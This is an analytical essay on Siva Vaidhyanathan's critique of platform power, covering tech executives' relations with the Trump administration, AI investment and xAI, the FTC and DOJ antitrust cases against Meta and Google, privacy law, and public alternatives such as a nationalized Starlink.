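At the University of Alabama in May 2025, Trump said of tech executives that "they all hated me in my first term" and were now flattering him. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Embraces Trump* (2026) quotes this as evidence that the companies ran a deliberate campaign to win his favor. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has represented many of Silicon Valley's largest companies, puts more of the blame on Trump, calling his demands "shakedowns" in The Mercury News' *‘Capitulation wrought by fear,’ top Silicon Valley executives mum to Trump’s extortion* (2025).

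Both descriptions can be true of the same payment, but the difference affects which remedies would work. Limits on political spending would help if companies are buying policy, but would do little for a company that pays because it fears an investigation.

Silicon Valley is also politically divided. Riccardi (2025) reports in *Even as tech bosses swing to the right* that almost seven in ten people there voted against Trump. The executives are divided too. On 21 January 2025 Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion venture by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to build AI data centers. The Dispatch recounts that Musk, who had just joined the administration, posted on X within hours that the partners "don't actually have the money."

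The administration has treated Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, most harshly. The Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk" after their contract negotiations broke down in early 2026. Thompson (2026) notes in *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology* that the government normally reserves this label for Chinese companies suspected of spying. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In October 2026 Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as a licensing system in practice, although Trump's executive order had disclaimed one.

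Officials may have had better reasons for the June order than for the Pentagon's label. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris. About a year later, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a powerful new model led the administration to reconsider. The authority to hold back a dangerous model is useful, but officials can also use it against a company that has merely annoyed them.

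The Anthropic cases show that the US government can constrain a technology company very quickly when it wants to, which Vaidhyanathan doubted in Musk's case. They fit better with a less prominent remark in his 2023 essay, that Russia and China had adapted an internet run by moguls to the needs of state suppression. Nothing in the American cases comes close to that, and applying the remark to them is an inference. Still, a government can control communication more easily when it only needs to pressure a handful of companies.

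### How AI investment leads to public money

Vaidhyanathan discussed AI in a 2025 convocation talk at the University of California, Santa Cruz. According to UC Santa Cruz's *The High Cost of Outsourcing Thought*, he examined the ideas behind the rush to deploy AI and asked what problem people hoped to solve with it. He also addressed its effects on collective intelligence and on habits of creativity and collaboration, continuing his earlier concern with deliberation.

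Vaidhyanathan discusses investment in the 2023 essay, where he focuses on venture capital, the money investors put into young companies in exchange for shares. He argues that because these investors try to create markets that do not exist yet, they have little data and often follow their instincts. Founders with a good pitch receive large sums for untested ideas. Capital that could have met real needs is wasted, and the company eventually collapses. His examples are Theranos, which sold blood tests that did not work, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He regards Musk as the leading product of this culture.

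Duke University's *Caution and Opportunity* reports that AI startups raised $192.7 billion in 2025, more than half of all venture capital. Theranos and FTX are poor comparisons for the AI boom because they were frauds, while the leading AI companies sell products that work and that a great many people use. The plausible danger is that these companies have spent too much too early.

Glickman and colleagues, not Vaidhyanathan, make a fuller argument about AI investment. Glickman is a historian, and Kak and Myers West run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. They start from the industry's belief that bigger models are better. These models need more chips, data centers and electricity, which companies have to pay for long before they know what customers will spend. They argue that private investors will take on that much risk only if someone backs the market, and that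 only the federal government is large enough to do so. The companies therefore present their expansion as a race against China, which makes any restraint look unpatriotic.

Some of the support is already in place. Glickman and colleagues cite a $1 billion federal loan to reopen the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will supply power for Microsoft's data centers, and another $1 billion for AI in Trump's 2025 budget law. Both sums are small compared with Stargate's $500 billion. So far the government has helped the boom more through permits, export deals and light regulation than with money. The claim that it will have to rescue investors is a prediction.

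Debt makes the prediction more credible. The Harvard Gazette interview *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble* (2025) explains that a default disrupts the wider economy much more than a loss to shareholders does. Some of the money also appears to return to its source, because the chipmaker Nvidia finances customers who then buy its chips. The interview adds that these companies could fail if AI grows fast but more slowly than they had hoped. Rapid technical progress since then has weakened the case that AI is mostly hype, but it does not guarantee that the borrowers will repay their loans.

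Glickman and colleagues cite the computer chip industry as a warning about state backing. In the 1980s American chipmakers, alarmed by Japanese competition, asked the US government for help and got subsidies, exemptions from antitrust law and a trade deal that secured them 20% of the Japanese market. Intel came to monopolize its field and then stagnated, and in 2025 the government took a 10% stake in it. This history is weaker evidence against state backing than it seems, because Intel led the world for decades before it fell behind, and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that overtook it, also began with state money. The better lesson is that governments should not suspend competition when they subsidize an industry.

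Duke University identifies Nvidia and TSMC as bottlenecks in AI, and nearly every developer of advanced models depends on one or both. The market for the models is much more open. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete closely, and Chinese developers release models that anyone can download and that trail the best American ones by some months. Customers who dislike one supplier can switch to another, so it is hard to argue that society already depends on a single AI company.

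Rising costs could still reduce the number of competitors. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. The figure does not measure concentration, because it does not show who owns the chips. But a new company that wants to train a leading model needs far more money than it would have two years ago.

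### The xAI forecast

In December 2023 Vaidhyanathan listed xAI among Musk's "moonshot vanity projects", which he thought unlikely to become viable in the market soon, if ever. Eleven months later xAI had raised more than $6 billion, according to the Taipei Times (2024). In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data center in operation.

He was wrong if he meant that xAI would stay marginal, but it is harder to say whether the company has become viable. The billions it raised are weak evidence of that, since by his own account venture capitalists often give large sums to companies with no viable business. xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose profit also includes Starlink and the rockets, so the group's results do not show that the AI business pays for itself. It may not have to for some time, since Musk can have SpaceX cover its losses from other income.

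## Antitrust, data protection and public alternatives

Vaidhyanathan has argued for breaking up Facebook since 2018, but he has never thought a breakup would be enough and has seldom expected one. In a ProMarket interview that year, he wanted the company to give up Instagram, WhatsApp and the virtual-reality firm Oculus. He also called US antitrust law "a shell of its former self" and was losing confidence that antitrust action would come in his lifetime. He therefore called data protection law the only reasonable response, though he expected nothing from Congress before 2021.

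Robert Gorwa, who studies platform regulation, complained in *The Last of the Unicorns* (2019) that *Antisocial Media* ends with only a few recommendations, perhaps because Vaidhyanathan had given in to his own fatalism. A month later Vaidhyanathan published a longer list in a Guardian column, *Regulating Facebook will be one of the greatest challenges in human history*, which Gulf News reprinted as *Why regulating Facebook should be a top global challenge*. He compared governments to people who respond to each storm and ignore the climate. Britain, for example, was proposing a duty to filter harmful content, while Ireland was investigating Facebook's handling of passwords. He wanted each country to decide how much power Facebook should have there, and then to combine advertising taxes, fines, limits on collecting and using data, disclosure about algorithms and, where the law allows, restrictions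 on content. He gave little indication of which measures should come first.

By 2021 he was even more doubtful. In The New Republic he called a breakup and greater legal liability "necessary, but insufficient". In WIRED he asked what would happen if every policy tool failed. That October, in *How to Fix Social Media* (Klobuchar, Clegg and colleagues, 2021), a Wall Street Journal collection of twelve short essays, he dismissed antitrust law and civil liability as "rusty tools" and treated reaching for them as folly, which is hard to reconcile with calling them necessary. He was more consistent about personal data. In all of these pieces, he wanted the law to restrict it.

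In 2023, Vaidhyanathan suggested that governments consider nationalizing satellite internet, but that proposal concerned a different company and a different kind of power. His public comments on AI have so far dealt more with the reasons for deploying it than with remedies.

### Splitting up Facebook

Vaidhyanathan wanted a breakup in 2018 partly because separate companies would each hold less data about people, but a breakup alone might not achieve that. Eby (2026) points out in *Is Antitrust Enough?* that when PayPal split from eBay in 2015, both companies kept the records of past transactions. Facebook and Instagram could do the same. A split would stop them from pooling what they learned afterward, but a court would also have to make them delete the old data.

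A breakup would reduce monopoly power but not scale, and it might not reduce Mark Zuckerberg's control. When a company spins off a division, its shareholders normally receive shares in the new company, so he could end up controlling three companies unless the court made him sell his shares. John D. Rockefeller kept his stake in the pieces of Standard Oil after the Supreme Court ordered its breakup in 1911.

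The legal scholar Genevieve Lakier (2020) makes a broader objection in *The Limits of Antimonopoly Law as a Solution to the Problems*. She argues that economic concentration did not cause surveillance, disinformation or anonymous harassment, so reducing it will not cure them. Smaller companies could still routinely sell access to user data. Even without WhatsApp, Facebook would still appeal to advertisers more than the Cleveland Plain Dealer. She allows that a breakup might make the companies more responsive to users and weaken their lobbying, but she expects the effects to be modest. Vaidhyanathan had reached much the same view by 2021.

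*No, the Government Shouldn't Break Up Facebook*, from the libertarian magazine Reason, defends the company more directly, though it responds to Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes, not Vaidhyanathan. It argues that users can leave Facebook, as they left MySpace and AOL. It admits that many people leaving Facebook went to Instagram, but takes this as further proof that Facebook has no iron grip on them. Facebook owns Instagram, so the example supports Vaidhyanathan. Reason argues more convincingly that established companies often use regulation to protect their position, noting that Zuckerberg and other executives were asking for new rules and offering to help write them.

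### The case against Meta

In December 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Facebook over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. A coalition of states filed a similar suit. Judge James Boasberg dismissed both complaints in June 2021. He found that the FTC had not properly supported its claim that Facebook held more than 60% of the market, and that the states had waited too long to challenge the purchases. The states appealed and lost. The FTC filed a fuller complaint, and its case eventually went to trial.

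Judge Boasberg ruled for Meta in the FTC's antitrust case on 18 November 2025. The FTC had defined the market as "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family, and had left out TikTok and YouTube. *Key Excerpts* (Lima-Strong, 2025) quotes the judge's evidence that users treat those two apps as substitutes for Meta's. When Meta's apps suffered an outage, people turned first to TikTok and YouTube. When TikTok briefly went offline in the United States, the largest share of the freed time went to Facebook, followed by Instagram. Boasberg thought Meta would lack a monopoly even if he left YouTube out of the market. The FTC also had to show that Meta held monopoly power at the time of the ruling, regardless of whether it had held that power when it bought its rivals.

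The ruling weakens one of Vaidhyanathan's arguments. In the 2019 column he wrote that Facebook faced no serious competition across most of the world, and he did not count YouTube as a competitor because it performs "different functions in our lives". Boasberg rejected much the same distinction. The ruling does not affect Vaidhyanathan's argument from scale, because competition from TikTok does not make a service with three billion users any easier to govern.

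The case also contains evidence of how competition changes a feed. Boasberg found that Facebook and Instagram had come to resemble TikTok, where users scroll through videos and posts recommended by AI. Meta told the appeals court that friends' posts now make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). Hughes, who supports a breakup, had warned in the Wall Street Journal collection that three rivals might compete more toxically for attention. Boasberg found it impossible to believe that users would prefer the apps of ten years ago. He may well be right, but users' enjoyment of a feed doesn't show that it helps them reason together as citizens.

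The FTC appealed the Meta decision in January 2026. Koenig (2026), in *FTC Must 'Scale A Slick Wall' To Revive Meta Suit*, reported that observers expected the decision to be hard to overturn. Matt Stoller, research director of the antimonopoly group American Economic Liberties Project, supported the case but hoped that the administration would not use the appeal to extort concessions from Meta (*FTC Appeal in Meta Case Should Serve to Uphold Antitrust Law*, 2026). An antitrust suit gives the government influence over a company for as long as it lasts, and this one has lasted six years. The FTC was still asking the appeals court to revive the suit in October 2026, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

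### Google keeps its businesses

The government did better against Google, at least at first. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly by paying phone makers, carriers and browser companies to make it the default. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had also broken the law in advertising technology. Google required publishers that wanted access to its advertising exchange to also use its software for managing their ad space.

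Neither judge ordered a breakup. In September 2025 Mehta let Google keep paying for default placement, citing new competition from AI and the harm a ban would do to companies such as Apple. A year later Brinkema declined to make Google sell any of its advertising businesses, but ordered it to open up its technology. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, objects that the Supreme Court has called divestiture the most effective antitrust remedy. He works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that all three attempts to break up a major technology company have failed, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

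So Vaidhyanathan's 2018 forecast was half right. The courts took antitrust seriously enough to find Google liable twice, but not to break it up.

The advertising case is directly relevant to his concern for newspapers, and it suggests Lakier went too far in saying antitrust enforcement would do nothing for local news. Google's conduct left publishers with less of the money advertisers spent on their sites. Gannett, the Daily Mail and other publishers have filed their own suits, and Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that they are opposing Google's attempt to postpone a trial during its appeal. Even if they win, local papers will still have to compete with Facebook for advertisers.

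The search remedies also show that competition and privacy can conflict. Mehta ordered Google to share data about users' searches with competitors, which may help them build better search engines. Eby objects that this simply lets more companies exploit the same data. Vaidhyanathan wanted more competition and smaller pools of data, but this remedy aims to promote competition by adding to competitors' pools of data.

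Both sides have appealed in the Google search case and asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. State enforcers want to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine. They argue that without a ban, Google can use the profits from its past violations to buy future defaults, Law360 reports in *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

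### Limits on personal data

Data protection law fits Vaidhyanathan's diagnosis better than antitrust does, because Facebook uses the same records of behavior to target advertisements and rank posts. Limiting those records would weaken both the targeting and the ranking, even at a company with many rivals. It would not change the number of users or the owner's control. Limits on collection alone would not end engagement ranking either, since a service can learn a great deal from what people watch and click on within it. Vaidhyanathan therefore wants to restrict how companies use data as well as how they gather it.

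Some evidence suggests that people would welcome such limits. Senator Amy Klobuchar wrote in the Wall Street Journal collection that more than 75% of Apple's users declined tracking when the company gave them a choice. She added that Facebook earned twice as much from Americans as from users in countries with stronger protections. That comparison is weaker evidence than she suggests, because advertisers pay more to reach Americans for other reasons too.

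In the New Republic essay, Vaidhyanathan also proposed a tax on data collection, modeled on cigarette and liquor taxes. He expected advertisers to bear the cost and move some of their spending back to places such as local newspapers. But he had told ProMarket three years earlier that newspapers track their readers too, and that The Wall Street Journal would run an advertising system as powerful as Facebook's if it could. The tax would therefore fall on many of the papers he wants to rescue unless Congress exempted them. Lakier's proposal to directly subsidize local papers avoids this problem.

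His other proposal would stop campaigns from targeting political advertisements within an electoral district, so all its voters would see the same ones. This addresses his complaint about contradictory promises. He says it would not violate the First Amendment, but he sounds too sure. Lakier thinks a general privacy law would probably survive in court, though she warns that judges closely examine laws that restrict information in order to target particular speakers, and a rule aimed at political advertisers might look like one.

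Vaidhyanathan was right to be pessimistic about Congress. Comprehensive privacy bills failed in 2022 and 2024, partly over whether federal law should override state laws. Gorwa noted in 2019 that the states were more promising. California was the first to pass a general privacy law, and about twenty states now have one.

### Lawsuits and fines

Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act protects online services from most liability for what their users post. Several contributors to the Wall Street Journal collection wanted to repeal or narrow it. Vaidhyanathan expects greater liability to reduce the damage only slightly. His theory helps explain why, since a court can compensate a teenager whom Instagram has injured, but nobody can sue over the gradual decline of public deliberation. Liability makes a company pay more for particular harms but leaves its size, ownership and political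 influence largely intact.

Lawsuits can still reveal information that a company would rather keep private. In July 2026, the highest court in Washington, D.C., refused to block orders that Meta disclose communications about its research on young users' well-being, according to Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*.

Fines have been less effective. In 2019, Vaidhyanathan predicted that Facebook would absorb the penalty it was expecting for privacy violations. The fine was $5 billion, a record for a privacy case, but Facebook's revenue that year was about $70 billion.

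### Why he rejects #DeleteFacebook

In 2018, news that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained millions of Facebook users' data prompted a campaign to quit the service. Vaidhyanathan told ProMarket that quitting would not measurably hurt Facebook. The company, he said, would keep its records of former users, follow them across other websites and buy more data about them. It was also growing fast in India, so it could withstand losing even 20 million Americans.

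Vaidhyanathan had suspended his own account because it was making him miserable, and he didn't mind others doing the same, but he objected to calling it politics. He argued that a boycott needs organization, visible members and a demand that its target can meet, and that it works best locally. He preferred campaigns for legislation, run by groups like the American Civil Liberties Union.

His numbers are less convincing than they seem. Facebook had about 220 million American users, and he says in the same interview that each of them brought in more revenue than a user anywhere else, so losing 20 million, or roughly one in eleven, would have hurt the company. He is more convincing when he doubts that anyone could organize such a departure, because it is hard to get 20 million people to leave a service where their friends are.

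Gorwa offers Nestlé as a counterexample to Vaidhyanathan's claim that a global boycott is silly. Campaigners, supported by research and an international network of activists, kept up a global boycott for seven years over the company's marketing of infant formula in poor countries, and Nestlé changed its behavior. But Gorwa concedes that this marketing was not central to Nestlé's business, whereas Facebook's business depends on collecting data.

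### Who would control a public Starlink?

At the end of his 2023 Nation essay, Vaidhyanathan argues that the United States missed its chance to make internet service a public utility. He therefore wants a serious study of the costs and benefits of nationalizing systems such as Starlink. Unlike a breakup or a privacy law, public ownership would end Musk's personal control. But if the United States nationalized the network, the federal government could still use it to cut off a region.

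He concedes that a "slapdash or jingoistic" version could extend American dominance, but writes that Musk's power means "we no longer have a choice." That passes too quickly over the danger of letting a president cut off service. In March 2025 the Trump administration temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images it had been providing through a government program. A nationalized Starlink would have given the administration a far more powerful means of pressure. In the Wall Street Journal collection, the conservative writer David French similarly warned that any power over online speech given to the Biden administration would pass to the next one.

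Cost is another obstacle. The Constitution requires the government to pay a fair price for property it takes, and investors valued SpaceX at well over a trillion dollars when it listed in June 2026.

Governments could instead share a network, which would make it harder for one leader to shut it off. They have done this before with Intelsat, which began in 1964 as a satellite consortium of several countries and remained under intergovernmental control until 2001. The European Union is also planning its own constellation, IRIS², with public and private money, and expects full service around 2030. A second network would give countries an alternative without anyone having to seize the first.

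### Platforms that do not sell advertising

In the New Republic essay, Vaidhyanathan put more hope in noncommercial services than in punishing Facebook. He praised Talia Stroud's Civic Signals and Ethan Zuckerman's Institute for Digital Public Infrastructure at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Noncommercial services have no advertisers to please, so they can be designed for conversation instead of engagement. But they do not reduce the existing companies' power unless many people switch to them.

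Neither Civic Signals nor Zuckerman's group has produced a rival to Facebook. Civic Signals became New_ Public, which works on small online spaces for local communities. Zuckerman's group has built tools that give people more control over their feeds. In 2024 he sued Meta for the right to release a browser extension that would let people unfollow everyone on Facebook at once, but a judge dismissed the case because he had not yet built the extension.

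Small size may be an advantage. The journalist Clive Thompson writes in the Wall Street Journal collection that civil online communities usually have a few hundred members, with regulars who welcome newcomers and calm arguments, but he admits that many users want a huge audience and will go wherever it is. Musk's purchase of Twitter gave them a reason to leave. Mastodon, a network of independently run servers whose software comes from a nonprofit, reached about 2.5 million monthly users in late 2022 and then lost more than half of them. Meta's Threads, which opened the following summer, had 400 million by 2025.

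Vaidhyanathan anticipated this difficulty, noting that people had cited Wikipedia as a model for almost twenty years without repeating its success elsewhere. Zuckerman and others want a tax on digital advertising to pay for nonprofit media, with expert committees awarding the money. Vaidhyanathan would also restore public funding for libraries, museums, schools and broadcasting, where people can practice deliberation away from any platform. He expects this to take decades and calls the plan "mushy and ill-defined." Congress has since done the opposite, taking back in July 2025 about $1.1 billion it had already approved for public broadcasting. This suggests that a public media fund would need income that politicians could not easily withdraw.
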